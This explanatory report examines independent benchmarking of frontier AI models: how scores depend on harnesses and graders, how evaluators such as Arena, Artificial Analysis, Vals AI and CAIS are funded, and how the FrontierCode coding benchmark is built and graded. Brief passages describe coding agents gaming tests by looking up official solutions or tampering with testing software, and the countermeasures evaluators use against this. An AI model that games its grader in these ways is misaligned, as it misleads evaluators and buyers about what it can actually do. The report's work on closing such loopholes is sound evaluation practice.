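# Third-party scoring of frontier AI models: independent benchmarks, agentic coding tests and the market for outside evaluation

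## What does it mean for an outsider to score a model?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, usually called labs, publish benchmark scores when they launch a new model, and buyers, journalists and officials use these scores to compare models. In third-party scoring, an organisation separate from the developer, called a third-party evaluator, designs the test, runs it or publishes the result. A score that the developer both produced and published is self-reported.

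In practice the two kinds appear side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 launch post for the model of that name, has about forty rows of scores. OpenAI wrote some of the tests itself and ran others written by outsiders. Two rows give Astra's position on indexes that belong to an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. On the broader index, Astra scored 61.2 and a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. A reader has to work through seventeen footnotes to find out who did what, and the footnotes don't cover every row.

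### The parts of a score

A small programming task shows where a score comes from. Flask is a Python library for building websites, and its users can group related pages into a "blueprint", which must have a name. A three-line check in the Flask project, shown in Supermodel Tools' *test_empty_name_not_allowed()*, tries to create a blueprint with an empty name and passes only if Flask raises a particular type of error. The code that satisfies the check, also on Supermodel Tools, takes two lines to test whether the name is empty and, if it is, stop and report that a name is required.

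To turn this into a benchmark task, an author removes the two lines, gives the model the rest of the code with a short description of the fault, and withholds the check. In this kind of work, called agentic coding, the model must find the right file among many, edit it and perhaps run the program to see whether the change works, all without step-by-step guidance. SWE-bench, a benchmark that labs often quote, consists of real repairs from Python projects, including Flask. On its 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified, an attempt succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and no existing test breaks, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The model's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds.

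Even the list of tasks can vary. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score just under 67% on the full set if it failed all the missing problems. That is the worst case, but gaps smaller than three points often decide launch-day rankings.

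The checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that was tested may also differ from the version on sale. For two tests in the Astra table, the scores OpenAI lists under Anthropic's Fable come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI warns that its own models, as tested, may behave slightly differently from ChatGPT because the tools and standing instructions differ.

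The harness, which some evaluators call a scaffold, is the software around the model during a test. It controls which tools the model has, what is kept in memory between steps and how the conversation is shortened when it gets long. On the Flask task, the harness determines whether the model can search the whole codebase, whether it can run anything before submitting its work, and how much of step three is still in its memory at step forty. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

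A far larger gap appeared when ARC Prize, a foundation that writes and runs its own tests, gave Astra a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for the same model on the same games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The standard harness is used to compare models from different companies under one minimal interface, while the second is used to measure what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% score near the top and explains it in a footnote.

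ARC Prize's results also show the influence of reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, so more effort does not always improve the result. With the second harness, the setting made little difference, and every score fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. Because the parts of a score interact, nobody can correct for one without knowing the others. Each figure in OpenAI's table is the model's highest score at any effort, so it may not describe the performance a customer gets at a cheaper setting.

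Models do not give the same answer every time, so a score also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an agent repairs the Flask fault three times out of four. Given three attempts, it will pass about 98% of the time if one success is enough, but only 42% of the time if all three must succeed. Evaluators call these measures pass@3 and pass^3, and Anthropic recommends the second kind where users need a good result every time. OpenAI reports 88.0% for a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software.

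The last component is the grader, which is the set of tests, rubric or judging model that determines whether an attempt succeeded. In the Flask example, the grader is the three-line check plus the project's older tests. An agent that rejects the empty name but raises a different type of error fixes the bug but still fails, which is fair only if the task description named the error. Anthropic mentions a real case in Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

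Some evaluators publish most of these parts alongside the score. One row of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* lists the model (Claude Opus 5), the effort (maximum), the harness (mini-SWE-agent), the score (42.7%, plus or minus 1.6) and the cost ($5,800). The next row lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6%, but in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex. Because both the model and the harness differ, it is unknown how much of the eight-point gap comes from the models.

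Even this quality of labelling is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 published results for the settings needed to rerun each test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For agentic benchmarks, the plan and the limits of the run were missing every time. The study drew largely on databases and leaderboards, so some of these settings may be in documents that its software never read, but a reader who has only the leaderboard would still lack them.

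Outsiders also have trouble getting a reliable connection to the model, a problem labs mostly avoid. When Epoch AI tested an open OpenAI model through several hosting companies, one host never received the effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers short. Faults like these can make an outside-run score, meaning one from a test the evaluator ran itself, wrong regardless of anyone's motives.

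### Five roles behind one number

Databases of results usually record independence as a single label. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a format with a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the evaluation. That is useful, but running the test is only one of five jobs. The others are writing it, grading the answers, paying for the evaluation and publishing the results. An evaluation can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

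SWE-bench Verified is a mild example of an independently run test with funding from a company whose models it scores. In February 2026 the benchmark's own team ran it on the current models, with the same instructions for each. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed results that the labs had not reported themselves, and noted that OpenAI had funded the selection of the 500 tasks. There is no sign that the funding gave OpenAI an advantage, as its best entry came sixth, but the funding did help determine which problems are used to score all the models.

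The roles are harder to separate for FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. It was written by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* credits more than twenty open-source maintainers with helping to write the tasks, and the company's researchers reviewed every task. Cognition also runs models on the benchmark, with Devin as one of the harnesses, and publishes a leaderboard. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes Cognition's figures, though Epoch AI neither wrote the test nor ran it. Cognition is separate from OpenAI but builds on OpenAI's models, and the Astra launch post includes praise from a Cognition executive. The FrontierCode scores in that post come from OpenAI, which gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions.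 OpenAI says that it did not tune the wording for the test. FrontierCode scores published in two places may therefore come from two different runners.

The word "independent" can mislead without being false. In a footnote on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI writes that it "independently evaluated all Claude models". The evaluation was independent of Anthropic, which makes Claude, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic and used its own model, GPT-5.4, as the grader.

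Who pays for an evaluation does not by itself determine whether the evaluator is independent. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies, supplied the credits for Epoch AI's experiments on connections. Epoch AI kept editorial control and reported faults in models it reached through OpenRouter, including the lost effort setting. One case is weak evidence, but it shows why the payer and the publisher should have separate entries.

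All this matters more because readers usually cannot check one party's figure against another's. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party.

### Four arrangements

Labs and outside evaluators deal with each other in four main ways, and the lab keeps hold of different things in each.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | What the lab controls |
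|---|---|---|
| The lab quotes a public leaderboard | The evaluator | Which results to quote, and which rivals to show beside them |
| The lab runs an outsider's benchmark itself | The lab | Checkpoint, harness, effort, number of attempts, and whether to publish |
| An outsider runs the test with pre-release access | The evaluator | Who gets access, to which checkpoint and for how long; often a say over publication |
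| An outsider does paid private work | The evaluator, under contract | The question, the budget and, in most cases, whether anyone else sees the answer |

The first row is usually the safest, but a lab can influence the scores before they are public. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, lets every lab test several variants of a model before release. In the second row, the outsider provides the test but the lab makes nearly every other choice, which is why ARC Prize counts only the scores from its own official runs as verified.

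Pre-release access, the third row, means permission to test a model before the public can use it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators can also set terms. ARC Prize, for example, requires labs to agree not to retain the test questions that pass through their systems.

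One firm can appear in more than one row. Artificial Analysis runs public leaderboards and also sells custom benchmarking, though its founders told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay them for better results. The arrangement can therefore differ between scores from the same firm, so the firm's name isn't enough to identify it. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which row a score belongs in. When a lab quotes a public index score for a model on the day it goes on sale, either the index's owner had early access or the lab calculated the score itself.

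The scores discussed so far measure capability, or how well a model performs some kind of task. A safety assessment tests whether a model could help to cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards prevent it from doing so. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, treats outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims on both points. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, covers the company as well as the model. A third party with access to non-public information checks the developer's safety and security claims, and its practices, against set standards. The methods also differ, and the guidance on automated evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards.

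### From academic tests to a business

Most of the early benchmarks for language models came from academics, and developers ran them on their own models. The weakness of that system was clear by 2023, when Meta's LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Batzner and colleagues trace the gap to different testing software. Public leaderboards such as the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena (now Arena) began to collect results in one place, and were followed by organisations whose main work is running the tests. Two founders started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023 and opened it to the public in January 2024, according to *Artificial Analysis*, the notes to their podcast interview. They complained that labs each prompted their models differently, and that Google had used more elaborate prompting to put its Gemini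 1.0 Ultra ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now publishes results from its own runs alongside figures from outside sources. Governments came later. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It has since started its own testing programme, which hides the test data from the models' developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme began with models that handle both images and text.

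## Who scores frontier models, and who pays them?

Readers rarely pay to see benchmark scores, so the organisations that produce them cover their costs in other ways. Some sell data to businesses that use AI, some sell evaluations to the labs, some are non-profits, and some make their money from another product and publish benchmarks as a sideline. The labs deal with all of them. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab is likely to be its customer, because it has to buy access to test a closed model unless the lab provides that access for free.

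### Firms that sell data and advice

Artificial Analysis lets anyone read its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, which compares models on intelligence, speed and the average cost of a task. The firm charges for the data behind the charts and for help in using it. A Pro seat costs $417 a month on a yearly plan, or about $5,000 a year, and lets one person download data, build charts and read the industry reports. Organisations with 150 or more employees negotiate a price for the Enterprise plan, which adds workshops, strategy advice, forecasts of the market for computing power and custom benchmarking.

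These products suit companies that are choosing which AI to use. On its page for business customers, Artificial Analysis also invites labs that want "private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch, but it lists no price. The firm's rule against selling better results also covers changes to the method and listings on the site, but it allows a lab to pay to see its scores privately before a launch.

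Artificial Analysis lists eight individuals and no labs as its backers, though some of the eight have ties to companies it measures. Meta, which develops its own models, hired two of the backers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, in 2025. A third, Guillermo Rauch, runs the web-hosting company Vercel. In September 2026, Vercel, IBM, NVIDIA and a smaller firm, Collinear AI, became launch partners in the Cyber Index Alliance, which supports a new ranking of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. Artificial Analysis (2026) built that ranking from three "partner-contributed and open benchmarks". The firm also compares the chips that models run on, including those made by NVIDIA, one of the alliance's partners.

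Vals AI concentrates on professional work such as legal research and financial analysis. The company says in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all of its own evaluations and creates many of the benchmarks itself. It raised $40 million in August 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, having raised only $5 million before that, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. The new round valued Vals AI at $400 million. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* relays the company's claims that its revenue was up eightfold on the whole of 2025, its customer count had doubled, and its team had tripled in six months. Without the starting figures, these multiples give little indication of the company's size.

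Vals AI also works with companies whose products it ranks. Its Web Search Index compares the search tools that AI agents use, and four search companies (Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily) are partners in it. Vals AI takes the sensible precautions of testing every search tool with the same model and harness and scoring the answers on a private set of unpublished tasks. Evaluators use the word "partner" loosely, and it can mean a supplier of tests, a company whose product is being tested, or both.

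### Arena and the sale of votes

Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, shows a user two answers to the same request without naming the models, and the user votes for the better one. Voters are unpaid, but the venture firm Felicis, an investor in Arena, points out that they get free use of leading models, often before general release.

In September 2025, LMArena began selling analysis of this feedback, under the name AI Evaluations, to labs, other companies and developers. Customers get a detailed evaluation, samples of the feedback behind it and a guaranteed delivery time. At launch, the company promised to keep the leaderboard free, to judge every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to reserve a sizable share of its testing for models already public.

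Labs were using Arena well before they could buy anything from it. By its own count, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated over 400 public models by April 2025. In a later pre-release test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared on the site under the codename Nano Banana.

Arena's paid service grew fast. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's income up to a full year, so it isn't what Arena has earned. It's also a less reliable guide to yearly income here than at a company that sells subscriptions. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that Arena's customers pay for what they use, and a lab between launches could presumably use much less.

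Felicis had earlier written that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That figure was almost certainly also an annualised rate rather than actual income, unless Arena had some other large source of income. The company had been selling the service for less than four months, and at December's rate it was earning about $2.5 million a month.

Investors have put money into evaluation companies ahead of their earnings. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). An earlier $100 million and the $150 million that LMArena announced in January bring the total to $450 million in about a year and a half. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena as well as in Vals AI, and its crypto arm backed Yupp, a rival to Arena that has since closed.

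Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, because Arena gathers users' preferences and sells them to labs. Labs can also use this data directly to improve their next models, and television ratings have no equivalent use. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgements and examples for training. Some spending that looks like evaluation may therefore be spending on model development.

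Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but closed on 31 March 2026 because it could not find enough demand for what it sold, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026). Arena still seems to have direct competitors, although The Next Web concluded that it had none left. According to Sacra, Design Arena, a smaller company with about ten employees and 5.3 million users, sells labs private evaluations, preference data and launch-day benchmarking. Scale AI had also started SEAL Showdown, a public ranking based on unpaid votes, a few days after Arena's paid service appeared, Bloomberg reported in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

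### Non-profits

Epoch AI, the ARC Prize Foundation and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publish scores without a subscription business like Artificial Analysis's. CAIS runs a dashboard intended to inform discussion of AI safety, and often has to rebuild other groups' benchmarks for it.

CAIS's coding score, for example, comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a test written by Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. CAIS runs every model with the same simple harness, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. During early runs, CAIS staff found that agents could look up the official solutions in a project's history or on the internet. They blocked both routes in their own version and contributed fixes to the public software that runs the test. Other evaluators can use that work for free, and Scale AI gets a sounder benchmark.

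Non-profit evaluators can also receive money from labs. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Non-profits also need access to models, and OpenRouter gave Epoch AI credits that covered some of that need. Such credits save the evaluator money but don't appear as income on the results page, so a reader who looks only for a fee would miss them.

### Companies with another product to sell

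Cognition, which wrote FrontierCode, earns its money from the coding agent Devin. Cursor, which publishes CursorBench, sells an AI code editor. Zapier, which created AutomationBench, sells software that connects business programs and automates routine work. These companies test models because they build on models from several labs, and a poor choice makes their own products worse. Publishing the tests also brings attention and may encourage labs to improve their models at the work the companies' customers need.

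Labs supply models to these companies and, in coding, also compete with them. OpenAI sells models to Cognition and offers its own coding agent, Codex. A benchmark from Cognition therefore comes from a firm that knows the work well and stands to gain from how buyers compare agents. That interest may or may not bias its scores, but it differs from the interest of a firm that sells only data.

Independent scorers also use tests that others wrote. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current version of the firm's main index. One is FrontierCode 2.0, and another is an adapted version of AutomationBench, which the firm added on 7 September 2026. A third, HLE-Diamond, comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that CAIS and Scale AI wrote. A buyer who uses the independent company's index score is therefore also relying on choices that Cognition,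 Zapier, CAIS and Scale AI made.

Labs contribute to these indexes too, sometimes only because an evaluator uses their models or tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which of two models had produced the better business document, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Google's models were among those ranked. OpenAI wrote the original tasks for that test, GDPval. Artificial Analysis chose the judge and ran the comparison, so neither lab controlled the result.

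Sellers of training data have the closest commercial tie to the labs. Scale AI, Mercor, Snorkel AI and Datacurve supply material for training models, such as worked examples, expert judgements or automatically checked practice tasks, so labs are their natural customers. The two largest are much bigger than the specialist evaluators. Sacra, an outside firm, estimates annualised revenue of $2 billion for Mercor in June 2026 and $1.5 billion for Scale AI. Even if these estimates were far too high, Mercor would still be several times Arena's size.

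For companies of that size, a free benchmark is probably worth more as advertising than as a product. It shows that the firm can write problems the best models can't solve, which is the skill it wants to sell to labs. However, a data seller can publish a test that exposes a weakness, then sell a lab examples that help fix it. The test may be good and the weakness real, but the seller profits when labs treat its benchmark as important.

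Meta also owns a large stake in Scale AI, which it bought in June 2025 in a deal that valued the company at $29 billion. Scale AI's benchmarks and leaderboards therefore score the rivals of one of its owners. CAIS's separate runs of SWE-Bench Pro are useful partly because Scale AI doesn't conduct them, though it still chose the public tasks.

### What a test run costs

Computation is the easiest cost to see. Labs bill by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives what Artificial Analysis said in early 2025 it had spent in total on a set of seven benchmarks. About a year later, when the suite had ten tests, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gave the firm's cost for Claude Opus 4.6. Vals AI's figures from autumn 2026 are for a single test, so they don't compare directly with the totals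 for a full suite.

| Period and unit | Model | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Early 2025, seven benchmarks | GPT-4o | $109 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| Early 2025, seven benchmarks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1,485 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| Early 2025, seven benchmarks | o1 | $2,767 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| Early 2026, ten benchmarks | GPT-5.2, maximum effort | $2,304 | The Decoder |
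| Early 2026, ten benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 | The Decoder |
| Autumn 2026, one test | Gemini 4 Argon | $15.68 | Vals AI |
| Autumn 2026, one test | Claude Opus 5.5 | $32.14 | Vals AI |

Evaluation costs jumped in 2025 because of models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 produced eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the seven benchmarks, and the run cost 25 times as much, so each token was also about three times as expensive. Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 testing twelve reasoning models, more than twice what it had spent on over eighty non-reasoning models.

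The cost of testing a model depends on both its output, the text it writes, and its input, the text it has to read. Claude Opus 4.6 cost more to test than GPT-5.2 in the 2026 run, although it wrote roughly 58 million tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote 130 million. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens, its output cost about $1,450. The remaining $1,000 or so presumably went on input. Input mounts up in agentic tests because the harness may send the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so a model that writes little can still be expensive to test if it takes many steps.

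A single agentic benchmark can now cost more to run than the whole suite did at the start of the year. Running Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 cost $5,800, over twice the total for Opus 4.6 on ten tests. At a Vals AI average of $32.14 a test, a set of 100 tests would cost $3,214 for one attempt at each and nearly $10,000 for three. The most expensive model is not always the best. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the Vals Index at about half the cost per test of Claude Opus 5.5.

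A scoring firm usually has to test each model more than once. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra separately at different effort settings, and each entry needs its own results. The firm also released two new versions of its index within four days in September 2026. When it replaces a test in the index, it has to run the new one on every older model it wants to keep in the ranking. It also tries to cover leading models within 24 hours of release, which leaves little time to wait for a discount or a grant.

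Evaluators also pay for machines and staff. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS prepared 731 separate computing environments, totaling 2.3 terabytes, and allowed an agent up to 100 minutes on each task. If every attempt used its full time, one run would take more than 1,200 machine-hours. The staff time spent finding and closing the loopholes isn't included in any token bill and may well have cost more than the computation.

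Usually the evaluator bears these costs and pays the lab for tokens, as Artificial Analysis did for its 2025 tests. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warned that rising bills would stop start-ups and academic groups from checking developers' claims, and called on the industry to support independent benchmarkers. The article came from DeepLearning.AI, the education company of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, and disclosed that Ng had invested in Artificial Analysis. Despite this financial interest, the warning is reasonable, because an academic group might find $5,000 to test one model but struggle to do so for every release.

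An evaluator with paying clients can spread the cost of testing among them. Arena's $100 million a year would cover about 40,000 runs at the price of the Opus 4.6 test, far more than anyone needs, so its customers are evidently paying less for computation than for a very large number of human judgements and the analysis of them. That income also helps support the free public scores, which come to depend on it.

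### What the evaluators do not publish

Scoring firms don't publish the prices they charge labs. Artificial Analysis lists the price of a Pro seat, but no fee for private benchmarking or launch support. Arena promises "flexible pricing" to non-profit institutions and developers of open models, but it publishes no standard rate, so the size of the discount is unknown. Outsiders can't tell whether two labs pay the same amount for the same work, or whether a large customer gets its results sooner.

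Contract terms matter as much as the fee. A contract for a private evaluation could let the evaluator publish freely, require the lab's consent to publish, or keep even the existence of the work secret. It could also bundle the evaluation with training data, advice or a launch-day announcement, so the price alone would not show what the lab had bought.

The hardest missing figure to work around is the share of income that comes from labs. Artificial Analysis publishes neither its revenue nor its headcount. Vals AI has announced how much it has grown, but not from what starting figure. Arena gives its total income and says that both labs and enterprises buy from it, but doesn't divide the total between them, so a reader can't tell whether losing one lab would cut its income by 2% or 30%. Sacra comes closest to an answer for Design Arena, describing its revenue as concentrated in a few large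 customers and weighted heavily towards AI developers.

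## How is an agentic-coding score produced?

FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition introduced in June 2026, is a good example of how a score is produced, from choosing a task to publishing a percentage. Cognition describes most of the steps and grades whether maintainers would accept the code as well as whether it works.

### Writing the task

The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. According to Cognition, the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Some tasks combine several past changes to a project, and others start from a request in the maintainer's own words. For SWE-bench and similar tests, software collected past repairs automatically.

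One published task involves jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write one helper function that prefixes each message with "warning:" and always sends it to the error output, then use that function throughout the program. The model receives a brief description and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. FrontierCode's descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Cognition wants the model to work out what the maintainer wants from the code, as a human contributor must.

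Each author then plays a lazy or hostile programmer, looking for a bad solution to the task that passes, and writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Cognition's agent Devin searches for further ways to cheat. The author must also write four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor reviews the result, and then Cognition's researchers do. The researchers also solve a random selection of the tasks themselves.

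A fix that a real project accepted can still be a poor reference solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 80% of tasks in the latest version of the benchmark, up from 60% in the first. Reviewers often found unusual cases that the original programmers had missed, and one automated check found a security hole in a project's published code. Benchmarks that take their answers straight from a project's history probably contain similar mistakes.

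### Freezing the project and running the model

Most programs rely on other people's software, which keeps changing. If an evaluator installed the latest versions before each test, an unrelated update could make a correct repair fail. Evaluators therefore put the project and the software it needs into a container, a packaged computing environment that starts in the same state every time.

Setting up a container for each task takes work, though tasks from the same project can share much of it. Epoch AI notes that 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench came from Django, a tool for building websites. Two Django tasks from the same month need nearly the same supporting software, so their containers can reuse the same files. Some tasks still don't run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones Epoch AI could validate on its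 own machines.

The evaluator then runs the model through a harness. On FrontierCode, the harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Devin and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The model works until it stops on its own or reaches a limit. The evaluator grades its combined edits, called a patch.

Where the grading takes place matters because an agent could tamper with the testing software in the container where it works. Datacurve, which sells training data to labs, publishes a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. In version 1.1, Datacurve extracts the patch from the agent's container and applies it to a clean copy of the project, so any changes to the testing software don't carry over.

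Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* reports that this and other fixes changed scores slightly. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at the extra-high effort setting but rose from 62% to 64% at high effort. Stricter grading alone shouldn't raise a score, so some of this movement is probably due to chance.

### Grading the patch

For each FrontierCode task, the maintainer divides the criteria into blockers and non-blockers. Blockers are requirements the code must meet for the maintainer to accept it, such as working correctly or leaving unrelated files alone. Non-blockers are marks of quality, such as readability. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If the weights add up to 10 and a solution misses only a readability criterion with a weight of 1, it scores 0.9.

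Cognition checks the criteria with six methods. The most familiar, which it calls classical, adds hidden tests to the project and runs them, much as in the Flask example. A command check runs one of the project's own tools, such as its formatting checker, and looks for an error. A scope check limits which files the model may touch and how much it may change. A reverse-classical check runs the tests that the model wrote for its own repair on the original faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code hasn't detected the fault.

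The last two methods need a language model to help with grading. In a prompt check, a model reads the patch and rates it against a written criterion, such as following the project's conventions. In adaptive classical grading, a model edits the hidden tests, or sometimes the project's code, so that names and wording match the solution. A correct repair can then pass even if it gives a function an unexpected name. But the model may change too much and let through a real fault that a fixed test would have caught.

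The jsonschema task shows how strict a blocker can be. Some of the program's warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new helper function for the first line and the ordinary error output for the rest. The user would see the same text, but the solution scored zero because it missed a blocker. Cognition's reason is that if a programmer later changed where the helper sends its messages, the remaining lines would go to the wrong place.

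That is a reasonable thing for a maintainer to care about, though others might have accepted the patch and fixed it later. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore mean either that the code failed or that it worked but one experienced person would have sent it back. Buyers who want maintainable software may find this score more useful than a test of whether the code works, but they are relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the criteria.

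### From five attempts to one percentage

Cognition runs each task five times. Suppose the scores on one task are 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The mean is 0.48, and the pass rate is 60% because three of the five attempts met every blocker.

Another model might pass only 48% of its attempts but get full marks whenever it passed. Its mean score would also be 0.48, although it would fail more often. Cognition publishes both the mean score and the pass rate, but Epoch AI charts only the mean. A buyer who has to redo every failed job would also want the pass rate.

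Cognition runs each task five times at every effort setting the model offers, averages the results across tasks at each setting, and reports the highest average. For a model with five settings, 100 tasks require 2,500 attempts.

The headline score also depends heavily on which tasks it covers. In the benchmark's first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (Diamond). If the same effort setting was best for all three sets, it must have scored about 87% on the easiest 50. Cognition led its launch results with the 13.4% Diamond score, which makes the benchmark look far from solved. Most later comparisons use Main.

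### What changed in versions 1.1 and 2.0

In version 1.1, Cognition began to distinguish fair from unfair use of the internet. An agent may look things up, but a run scores zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks, drawn from more projects, and they include security fixes and speed improvements. Its reference solutions change an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition also added criteria for thoroughness. If the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

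The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, which would lower scores even if the work were no harder. If a model met each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on 48% of attempts at a task with seven blockers, but on only 35% with ten. Scores from the two versions therefore can't show whether a model has improved.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
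|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Cognition is ranking its own model, SWE-2, on its own test. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published when Cognition launched the model in September, gave the 50.0% score in its opening paragraph and noted that this was within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0 of the test, SWE-2 ranked below Grok and Gemini, which it had beaten on version 1.1.

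The table gives little evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, which could explain a drop like that. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new tasks. Both models seem to struggle with larger jobs. Cognition also published the less flattering result, which counts in its favour.

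### How large is the margin of error?

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points on version 1.1 and by 2.7 on version 2.0. Whether these leads show that it is the better model depends on how much the scores could have differed by chance. The calculations below use illustrative assumptions, not figures from Cognition.

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work someone might give a model, and another hundred tasks would produce a somewhat different score. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the mean) of 0.40, the standard error of the mean for 100 tasks is 0.40 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.04. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points, so Opus 5.5's 54.6% would be compatible with anything from about 47% to 62% on work of this kind.

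Running each task more times improves precision only slightly. If chance differences between runs contribute a standard error of 1.5 points to the final score, ten runs of each task instead of five would narrow the interval only from ±7.8 to ±7.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow it to about ±5.5. But at 40 hours a task, another hundred FrontierCode tasks would take maintainers at least 4,000 hours.

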